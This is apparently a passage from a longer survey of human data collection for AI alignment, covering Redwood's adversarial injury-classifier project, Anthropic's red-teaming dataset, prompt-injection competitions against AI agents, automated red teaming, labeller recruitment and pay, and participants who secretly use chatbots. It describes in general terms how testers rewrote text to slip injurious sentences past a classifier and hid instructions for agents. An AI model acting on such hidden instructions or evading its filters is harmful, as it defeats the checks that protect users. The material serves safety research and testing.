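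All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
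|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Players know about provoking weaknesses, but this combination of ideas goes against the usual principle of not exchanging a queen for less valuable pieces. The grandmaster first solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, and then solved two of four new ones.

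All four players improved, but the evidence is weaker when broken down by concept. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. A sign test, which considers only the direction of each change, gives p ≈ 0.11. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, if each concept counts as one observation, the changes they report imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

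It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or only that the puzzles had surprising answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than examples of a concept. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

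The study also differs from Hubinger's procedure. AlphaZero is trained to win games, not to predict data, so the researchers skipped the check for optimisation. The grandmasters also never looked inside the network. The researchers used the interpretability method to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, much as players already learn from chess programs.

No one had to put the concepts into words, either. The researchers described some of them but warned that the descriptions might not capture them fully. A chess player can use an idea that she recognises only from examples, and can trust AlphaZero's judgement because it wins. Someone using a model's concept about economic policy would have no such record of wins to rely on, and would probably have to explain the concept to others before they could check it.

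## Writing adversarial examples by hand

People can look for dangerous behaviour in a model by writing adversarial examples that bring it out, instead of inspecting the model's insides. Developers can train the model on these examples, but they also want to know how rare the remaining failures are, which a deliberate search alone can't measure.

In image recognition, an adversarial example is usually a picture changed so slightly that the right answer stays the same. But people who attack a language model can often write whatever they like, so someone has to read each result and decide whether the model failed.

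### The cycle

The work follows a cycle with five steps:

1. Developers define the failure precisely enough for different people to recognise it.
2. People search for inputs that cause it.
3. Other people label the results.
4. Developers retrain the model on the labelled examples.
5. People attack the new model, and developers measure how much longer the next failure takes to find.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the setting in which this cycle matters most, where a single failure could be catastrophic. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one but can't check every output. Developers might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the deployed model produces hundreds of millions.

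### Estimating how rare failures are

If a model fails on a fraction p of ordinary inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs a sample so large that a model with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

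The developer therefore needs about 30,000 inputs without a single failure, or about 47,400 if the test allows one failure. A model that passes could still fail many times, since a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would produce almost 10,000 failures in 100 million outputs.

Comparing two models takes far more data. A developer would need about 471,000 random inputs for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that retraining has cut the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

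The labels also have to be extremely accurate. Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each of about 100,000 ordinary examples, and the two labels differed on 0.39% of them. At that rate, the labels would differ on about 117 of 30,000 examples, while a model that fails once in 10,000 inputs would fail on about three.

Searching for failures deliberately is much cheaper than labelling random examples. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Ziegler and colleagues worked, estimated that finding one failure of its first model by labelling random examples would cost about $10,000. Contractors who searched for failures with a purpose-built tool found one for about $8.

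The hit rate of a search doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. A tester might succeed in one attempt out of ten with inputs that ordinary users write once in a thousand conversations or never. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a high failure rate, because the testers may have overlooked a common kind of input. The hit rate is a better guide to how often the model fails when users are trying to make it fail, provided the testers are as skilled and persistent as those users.

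### Redwood's injury project

Redwood chose a task simple enough that people without special training could recognise a failure. A language model read three sentences from a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely the new sentence was to contain an injury and rejected it if the estimate was too high. The classifier failed when it accepted a sentence that contained an injury.

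The fourth sentence counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut and to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death also counted.

Redwood hired contractors mainly through Upwork and Surge. In the first round, the contractors wrote examples while watching the classifier's score. GPT-3 then paraphrased their examples to produce more. In the last round, contractors rewrote existing passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. They could change the fourth sentence as well as the first three, so some examples contained sentences that the story model might never have written.

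Labellers marked each example as injurious, not injurious or unsure. In training, the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious to make the classifier more cautious.

| Source of the training examples | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, selected to contain more injuries than usual | 166,210 | 10% |
| Contractors without the tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
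| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors were supposed to submit an example only if they believed it described an injury, but labellers agreed with them on fewer than half of the first-round examples. This is a good reason to have one group search for examples and another label them. Without the labellers' check, Redwood would have trained the classifier to reject many harmless sentences.

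To measure progress, the researchers timed contractors as they attacked the first classifier and the final one:

| Average time to find a failure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

After adversarial training, a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37. The final classifier resisted most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that retraining left old weaknesses in place without adding many new ones.

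The random test could not show any improvement because the classifiers missed very few injurious sentences from the start. Of 2,447 such sentences among about 100,000 ordinary examples, the first and final classifiers each missed two, and a version from partway through the project missed three. The misses were this low because the researchers could set a very strict threshold. The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the story model could generate replacements, so raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

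The misses were hard to judge. Together, the classifiers missed only four different sentences, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious. In another, someone tells a character that he "didn't look so good" the last time they saw him, which could mean he had been hurt, ill or drunk.

Contractors also tended to produce borderline cases, such as a sentence that only hinted at an earlier death. One of the researchers, using the same tool, needed about an hour to find a sentence that the classifier accepted even though a character's heart exploded and he died instantly. The average time per failure therefore depends on who is searching and how serious a failure has to be to count.

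After publishing the paper, the researchers decided that their original announcement had been too positive. They had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but had not succeeded. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would make it harder to attack in the same way but no more reliable elsewhere.

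The researchers blamed their own instructions for the borderline examples. They had asked contractors to make the classifier's score as low as possible while ensuring the sentence still involved an injury, which rewarded hinting at injuries over describing them plainly. They had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so a tactic that worked could be reused. In hindsight, they would have rewarded the most blatant failures and retrained after many small batches. They did not regard the project as strong evidence against adversarial training, because these mistakes could explain the weak results.

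### Anthropic's red-teaming dataset

Redwood's contractors all looked for one narrowly defined failure. Red-teamers, who act as someone trying to misuse a system, often look for a much broader range of failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early data collection at Anthropic. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful.

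At each turn of the conversation, the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to find a failure and produced the comparisons that Anthropic used to train a reward model for harmlessness. At the end, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. Workers considered about 35% of their attempts successful, but this rate should not be used to estimate how often the assistant caused harm in ordinary conversations, because the workers were trying to elicit harmful replies.

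The researchers tested models of three sizes with different safety measures. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. The hardest system to attack generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful, but it often avoided harm by being evasive.

The researchers paid crowdworkers at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attempt, and estimated that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times higher. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attempts. Most workers received a fixed amount for every five conversations, which encouraged some of them to reuse one question with a few words changed. This made the dataset larger without adding much variety. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found kinds of attack that were missing from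 the dataset.

### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. To see how much opinions differed, they asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa between the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Kappa among the reviewers alone was 0.55 for success or failure.

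Suppose raters call 35% of attempts successful. Two raters would then agree by chance in 0.35² + 0.65², or about 54.5%, of cases. With a kappa of 0.49, they would actually agree in 0.545 + 0.49 × (1 − 0.545), or about 77%, of cases and disagree on nearly one conversation in four.

Even with Redwood's precise definition, labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples, about 26 times the rate for ordinary text. Some of this is to be expected, because a classifier that has learned to catch obvious injuries leaves mostly doubtful ones to find, and people disagree most about those. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, labellers of the test examples also had no "unsure" option, so many borderline cases were recorded as injuries.

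A narrower definition of harm makes labels more consistent, but the model may then learn nothing about harms outside that definition. Some outputs are hard to label because judging them takes expertise, not because people's opinions differ. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers had asked for dangerous technical instructions, but the researchers could not tell whether these workers knew enough to judge if the answers would work.

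### Human and automated search

By 2025, public competitions had become a way to recruit many more testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran for about a month in March and April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Testers won prizes based on how many attacks succeeded, how quickly they succeeded and whether they were the first to succeed.

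*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition in which people attacked AI agents with malicious instructions hidden in material the agents read. The 464 participants held 271,588 chats with 13 models and submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The successes amount to 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of chats, because participants could try an idea several times before submitting it. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised their order to keep participants from concentrating on a famous model or the first one on the list.

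Automated search can make far more attempts than people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared the two on the same challenges and found that automated methods had higher success rates on most of them. Automated methods did best on challenges that systematic search could solve, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning.

Comparing people with programs by success rate can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that competitions attract both experts and beginners, and that a human attempt costs far more than an automated one. Suppose that 10 experts succeed in 20% of their attempts and 90 beginners in 1%, and that everyone makes the same number of attempts. The average is 2.9%, so a program that succeeds 5% of the time would seem better than people, although the experts succeed four times as often as the program.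 Comparing the cost of finding each new kind of failure would be fairer, and would not reward either side for finding the same weakness repeatedly.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive and likely to miss some kinds of attack, and favours combining automation with human oversight. But automated testing also needs a way to check whether an attack has succeeded. Redwood tried to train a language model to write adversarial examples and gave up, partly because it had no automatic way to check whether a sentence really described an injury. The model often wrote harmless sentences that a classifier wrongly rejected, instead of sentences about injuries that the classifier missed.

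Developers now often use another model as the judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) did so for some kinds of harm and used automatic detectors for others. The paper lists this as a limitation and describes human evaluation as preferable, but notes that judging some outputs would have required specialised expertise. Automating the search removes much of the writing, but people may still be needed to judge the results.

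### The strain on the people who do it

Content moderators read or watch harmful material that somebody else made, while red-teamers also have to imagine what a malicious person would want, play that person, and help produce the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this adds risks. It cites reports of red-teamers with persistent guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. It also cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real, and to a lesser degree even when she communicated only by text.

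Anthropic's early experience was much more positive. In a survey of people who reviewed its red-teaming conversations, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several said they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional, and its 49 responses came from only 15 people. The reviewers could also skip a conversation after previewing it, and they read attacks that others had written.

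The evidence of harm is limited too. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who work with potentially harmful content and interviewed 22, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Nobody yet knows how common serious harm is, or how much it depends on the subject matter and the hours.

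Employers can still take precautions. Anthropic warned people about the content, let them choose their topics and encouraged them to take breaks. The reviewers also had a group chat with the researchers, and Anthropic paid them by the hour because specialists had advised that quotas add to the stress. Hourly pay would also have removed the attack writers' incentive to submit the same question many times. Many of the tools that protect content moderators, such as blurring or removing colour, work on pictures and video but don't help people reading text.

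Some precautions that protect testers make the data less informative. Testers should be able to avoid any topic that distresses them, but the most disturbing subjects may then receive the fewest attempts. If few attacks on such a subject succeed, the model may be safe, or it may be that few people were willing to test it.

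## Recruiting, instructing and checking the people

Researchers collecting verdicts on debates follow much the same steps as those collecting adversarial examples. They choose people who can do the task, teach them, give them software to work in, pay them, and check their work. A mistake at any step affects the data and can look like a finding about the alignment proposal. For example, Redwood's contractors wrote many borderline injuries partly because their instructions rewarded hints.

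### Choosing and screening people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes in unusual detail how people were recruited and trained to compare summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers first made many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. New recruits completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

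On subjective tasks, screening for agreement with the researchers selects people with similar tastes, so later agreement figures will be higher than they would be with a wider group. If the task has known answers, as in a debate about a hidden story, researchers can screen for accuracy instead.

Liu and colleagues recruited the 369 people in their debate study through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They required fluent English and a 100% approval rate, meaning that researchers had accepted all of the person's earlier work. An approval rate is a weak filter, because researchers accept nearly everything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined the Prolific records of 408 people and found approval rates above 99%, even for work done with a chatbot's help.

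Testing whether people understand the task reveals more. Liu and colleagues asked participants what they were supposed to do, allowed two attempts, and turned away anyone who failed both. The rest judged a practice debate with immediate feedback before the real one. But a comprehension test doesn't measure specialist knowledge. Missing knowledge shows up as poor accuracy on questions that experts have already answered, so a data collection project that needs specialists should include some of those questions from the start.

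### Writing and piloting instructions

If researchers only ask how good a summary is, each labeller has to decide what matters. The instructions in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant for each of four qualities, with examples. For accuracy, even a small claim that was not in the original post limited the score to at most 5. A few labellers tried the task first, and the researchers answered their common questions in the final instructions.

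People often disagree about the standard when they agree about the facts. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined part of a popular Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. They looked for the causes of disagreement in the cases where their own annotators agreed least:

- In 37%, annotators saw the same fault but differed over how serious it was.
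- In 29%, they valued different things, such as a direct answer or a helpful follow-up question.
- In 28%, the question was subjective, often with too little context to judge it.

Clearer instructions could reduce the first two by ranking the criteria and giving examples of minor and serious faults. They would help less with a request for travel advice, because annotators would still know nothing about the person asking.

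Detailed instructions can also lead labellers to judge answers by criteria that ordinary users don't share. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, and gave their labellers detailed criteria. When they compared the model's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they hired new contractors and gave them minimal instructions, in case the detailed criteria didn't match those of real readers. As a result, they knew less about why the contractors preferred one answer to another. A developer who wants to train a model to a defined standard still needs detailed instructions.

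A pilot can reveal a misunderstanding before it affects the whole collection. If 10% of people misread an instruction, a pilot of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If 2% misread it, the chance is only 33%. Liu and colleagues had planned to pause once, after 20 participants, but used checkpoints at 20, 80 and 160 before admitting the rest. At each pause, researchers should look for confusion and technical faults. They should avoid using the results to decide when to stop, because repeatedly checking the main result and stopping when it looks good leads to finding too many effects that aren't real.

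### Building the interface

The options on the screen limit what people can report. Yeh and colleagues found comparisons in which both replies gave harmful advice, or both were false or irrelevant. The original labellers had no way to record that both were bad, so they had to choose more or less at random. The data don't show which choices were arbitrary, and a reward model learns from all of them.

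The order in which people see things also matters. In the Reddit project, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they read the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. Liu and colleagues asked judges about biased arguments only after the verdict, because asking earlier would have prompted them to look for such arguments.

An interface can also make checking easier. Nakano and colleagues had their model quote passages from the web pages it used, so that labellers could judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research. They also collected several annotations besides the overall preference, but used only the preference in training. Extra questions take time, so a team should know how it will use the answers before adding them to the interface.

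In the debate study, participants had to open the turns in order and wait for a countdown before continuing. The countdown assumed a reading speed of 600 words per minute, and the researchers later excluded anyone who had read faster than 400. A slower countdown would have prevented these exclusions, but it could not have made people read. It would also have stopped the researchers from using speed to identify people who were skimming.

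### Setting pay and working out a budget

Paying people for each item rewards speed, which shows up as very short completion times or near-copies of earlier work. The labellers in the Reddit project earned an hourly wage instead. In *Background Summarization of Event Timelines* (2023), software removed people who finished too quickly, and everyone who passed the time check received a bonus. Pay averaged $14.91 an hour.

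Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes of work, or $18 an hour, and added $0.50 for a correct verdict. They had planned a $1 bonus but reduced it to save money. Of the 400 people who finished, they excluded 29 for reading too fast and two for failing a question about the story.

Suppose another team wants the 708 usable judgements needed to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. With the same pay and the same rate of exclusions, its budget would be:

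| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants kept | 369 ÷ 400 | 92.25% |
| People to recruit | 708 ÷ 0.9225 | 768 |
| Basic pay | 768 × $4.50 | $3,456 |
| Bonuses, if everyone is right | 768 × $0.50 | $384 |
| Maximum payment to participants | $3,456 + $384 | $3,840 |

The platform's fees are extra. If 65% of people earn the bonus, halfway between the two expected accuracies, the team would pay about $3,706. The budget includes people whose answers the team will discard, because they still have to be paid, but it has no safety margin. Even if the true exclusion rate is exactly 7.75%, recruiting 768 people leaves about a 45% chance of getting fewer than 708 usable judgements. Recruiting 780 would reduce that chance to about 5% and raise the maximum payment to $3,900.

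Another 46 people withdrew from the debate study and two ran out of time. A team should compare such losses across conditions, because if more people abandon long debates than short ones, the two groups that remain may differ in patience as well as in what they read.

Experts cost much more. In 2022, Matt Putz and Rudolf Laine (writing as L Rudolf L) interviewed about 15 alignment researchers while deciding whether to found a company to supply human data. One researcher's team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better feedback. The same researcher had ruled out collecting feedback on code quality because software engineers' time was too expensive. The debate study would use 192 hours of time from 768 participants. Tripling its rate from $18 to $54 an hour would raise basic pay to $10,368, and each additional $100 an hour would add $19,200.

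Payments to participants also don't include the cost of the researchers' time. One person at OpenAI told Putz and Laine that about 60% of the WebGPT team's effort went into data collection, which produced around 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions and 21,500 comparisons between answers. This is a single estimate for one project, but workers' pay was also a small part of the cost of Anthropic's red-teaming.

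### Scheduling work that passes between people

One person judges a debate in one sitting, but a decomposition may pass through several people. Suppose five people in turn each spend ten minutes on a question. If the question waits four hours on average between people, 50 minutes of work takes almost 17 hours. Hiring more people helps only if it shortens these waits. A team can keep everyone busy by running many questions at once, but if it finds a fault in the instructions, it may have to redo all the questions.

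80,000 Hours lists this kind of scheduling among the main parts of the job. The software also has to stop people from checking their own work or judging two debates about the same text. It should record who did each step and when. Without this record, the researchers will see that some final answers are poor, but won't know whether the first person, the last one or a rushed handover was at fault.

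People at later steps can report problems with the material they receive. Wu and colleagues asked labellers to combine summaries written by other people and let them comment on those summaries. A second labeller often reviewed a piece of work in detail, and the first could respond. 80,000 Hours suggests dividing contractors into more and less trusted groups, so that the more trusted ones can check the others.

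### Measuring agreement

The usual first check is to give two people the same cases and count how often they agree. Like Fleiss's kappa, Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it is designed for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each decide the same 100 debates. They agree on 80, and each of them chooses answer A in 70. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of cases and both would choose B in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. They would therefore agree 58% of the time by chance:

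κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The judges agree on 80 of the 100 debates, but their agreement beyond chance is only about half of the maximum possible. If each judge had chosen A in 50 debates, the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.60.

Neither figure shows whether the judges are right. Exactly one judge is right in each of the 20 debates on which they disagree, so their average accuracy is 90% if they are both right in the other 80 and 10% if they are both wrong in all of those. Kappa is 0.52 in both cases. Low agreement is more informative, since two judges who agree on only 60% of two-answer questions cannot average more than 80% accuracy.

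The 369-person study suggests how judges could come to share an error. Its judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when that debater spoke second. Judges who favour the first speaker will often agree with each other when they are wrong. When the culprit's accuser speaks second, a majority vote among three independent judges would lower accuracy from 41% to about 37%. Speaking order may not fully explain the gap, though. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder to solve.

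### Checking quality over time

Researchers need several people to judge some of the same cases. In the Reddit project, most comparisons went to one labeller, but 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Requiring 90% agreement from labellers would have demanded more than the researchers achieved among themselves. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, but discussion can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer.

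Small samples make it hard to identify a weak labeller. With 50 shared questions, a measured agreement rate of 77% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the labeller's true rate could be close to 65%. With 200 questions, the margin falls to about six points.

Labellers' standards can also change as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, the researchers included in most batches a comparison between a summary from the same early model and one written by a person. Because the model stayed the same, a rise in how often labellers preferred its summaries would probably mean that their standards had changed. They found little change beyond random variation.

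Removing work that a check identifies as poor isn't always the best response. In the Reddit project, leaving out labellers with lower agreement did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them in training still worked better than leaving them out. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually bought only one label per comparison, because buying three would have meant a third as many comparisons.

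Researchers running an experiment could choose exclusions that favour the result they want. Liu and colleagues registered a plan to exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but didn't say what the checks would be. They added a limit on reading speed later, and it accounted for 29 of the 31 exclusions. They reported the change, but a team can avoid this suspicion by specifying every rule in advance and publishing the results with and without the exclusions.

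Another warning sign is a few people supplying most of the data, because the model may learn their habits. OpenAI researchers told Putz and Laine that they had often received most of their data from a few people. *Background Summarization of Event Timelines* limited each worker to 333 of 1,000 tasks, which still allowed one person to do a third of the work.

The last step is to revise the instructions and collect again. The researchers Putz and Laine interviewed said they rarely went straight from a plan to a finished dataset. They learned what to ask for by seeing what contractors produced, and several considered this part of the research. After each revision, some of the data follows the old instructions and some the new, so a team should record which version each person saw and have people redo a sample of the older work.

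### Participants who ask an AI

A participant can paste a debate into a chatbot and submit its verdict, in which case the experiment measures the chatbot's judgement. Sehgal and colleagues observed such use directly by matching the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with their Prolific records. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% included a response that ChatGPT had supplied or materially helped with. The researchers detected no rise in this rate over time.

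Although 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 21 of them (about 5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.4%. Identifying a few heavy users would remove most of the problem, but platforms have little information to identify them with. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

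The true rate could be higher, because most of the donors also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week may be more likely than others to use it on studies. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, which is a concern for debate experiments. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in total and found that rates also varied by platform, from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as disabling copy and paste reduced the use of AI but did not necessarily improve the data.

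Researchers mostly recognise AI-written answers by their style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing AI-written ones. Of those 44, 64% mentioned the writing style and only 11% used automated detectors. A debate verdict is a single click, so it has no writing style to check. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for open-ended answers doesn't examine.

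Asking judges for a short written reason gives researchers something to check. It also helps detect AI agents that complete a whole survey without a person. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine such agents in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. No single check reliably caught them all, but written answers distinguished them from people best. Video checks may also work. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video check, compared with 17% of agents.

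The damage from chatbot answers depends on what the data are for. In an experiment, suppose debate raises people's accuracy by ten percentage points, but 10% of verdicts in both groups come from a chatbot that is equally accurate with or without the debate. The measured rise would be nine points, and the team would need about 23% more participants to detect it. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the effect would be negligible, with a measured rise of 9.9 points. If the data are used as a training signal, the chatbot's answers would teach the model another model's preferences, so the developer would unknowingly be doing some reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

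### Buying data or collecting it in-house

A laboratory can pay a supplier to do some of this work. For WebGPT, OpenAI used Surge mainly to find contractors, and built the interfaces and managed most of the project itself. The people Putz and Laine spoke to at OpenAI were generally satisfied with Surge, but had trouble getting very capable contractors for consistent amounts of time. They also wished that someone at Surge had understood the project better. One researcher said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than carrying it out.

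Many of the researchers Putz and Laine interviewed lacked skilled raters more than they lacked raters overall. They wanted people who could make subtle judgements, such as whether a study was well constructed. One team asked its raters to compare answers because it didn't trust them to give scores from 1 to 10. The team's researcher had spent a month screening raters, writing test examples and adjusting instructions, and thought an outside organisation might have cut this to as little as a day.

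Putz and Laine decided that these complaints did not justify a new company. The researcher with the strongest complaints had not yet tried Surge, and those who had were mostly content. Much of the difficulty came from working with people at all, which a new supplier couldn't change. Researchers also wanted to revise their tasks constantly, which is easier with a colleague than with a contractor. Putz and Laine imagined that even a company that did better than expected would have only about ten staff after five years, working on a handful of projects.

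But they also considered that a competitor might keep existing suppliers honest and could take over if Surge failed or lost interest in alignment research. Putz and Laine put the chance of losing the best supplier at perhaps 10%, and thought the next best would probably not be much worse.

In a comment, one reader pointed out that Surge had programmers but no ready supply of people with medical expertise, and that sandwiching experiments need many kinds of specialists. Another doubted that medical knowledge would help with the core alignment problem. The first replied that medicine was only an example, and that sandwiching needs tasks that take niche expertise to do and evaluate.

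Another commenter suggested building tools that connect people closely with a model while it trains, instead of returning a batch of labels hours later. Such tools might make debate and amplification more practical. The interviews were poorly suited to detecting this need, because Putz and Laine asked about problems researchers already had. A team that had never tried amplification with real people would have had no reason to complain about the tools.

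The market has since changed in ways that strengthen the case for their decision. Firms that recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and assess training data have grown into a substantial industry, which meets part of the need the first commenter described. Large laboratories have also brought more of the work in-house. This had begun by 2022, when Anthropic was hiring its own data team, OpenAI was advertising for one, and DeepMind had access to Google's. Smaller research groups still depend on outside suppliers.

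### The risk of speeding up capabilities

The same workforce and software that collect debate verdicts can also collect data to make a commercial model more capable. Putz and Laine considered serving only alignment researchers to avoid this, but those researchers disagree about which work counts as alignment. Some regard RLHF as capabilities research, because it makes models more useful and attracts investment. Better data might also give developers false confidence by making a model seem aligned without changing what it would do in untested situations.

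Putz and Laine replied that techniques that improve alignment in today's models are worth pursuing because they keep researchers in touch with evidence and may still be useful later. They didn't think the risk of superficial alignment outweighed these benefits. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, expecting that making current systems safe and useful will differ considerably from doing the same for far more powerful ones. It says people in this work must be able to judge when to refuse it.

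If laboratories can already buy such data elsewhere, a new supplier would have little effect on capabilities, but it would also contribute little to alignment unless it offered something that only alignment researchers needed. The risk also depends on the purpose of the data. A few hundred verdicts collected to test whether debate works would add almost nothing to a commercial model, whereas thousands of expert demonstrations could add a lot. A supplier that wants to limit the risk therefore has to know how each customer will use the data, and has to be willing to lose business as a result.

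## When a model can take the person's place

A participant who submits a chatbot's verdict spoils an experiment on people, but many developers now deliberately use AI verdicts to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) traces this method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), to *Constitutional AI* (2022) and *RLAIF* (2023). In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, people write a short list of principles instead of making thousands of judgements about which answer is less harmful. A model then applies those principles when it criticises, revises and compares answers.

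AI judges are cheap and fast, and some of the work they assess is now too long for people to read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 730,000 words, which a person reading 250 words per minute would need about 50 hours to read. Programs can check part of this work, but tests don't show whether code will be easy to maintain. People are still involved in the process. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that attempts to fix unreliable AI labels often bring experts back to write scoring rubrics and select data.

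### What makes a verdict right

Whether a model can replace a person depends on what makes its verdict correct. A reward model in RLHF learns to imitate human raters, so it succeeds if it predicts what they would say, even when they are wrong. If the raters favour long answers, a perfect imitation will also favour long answers. Developers can test such a model just by comparing its verdicts with people's.

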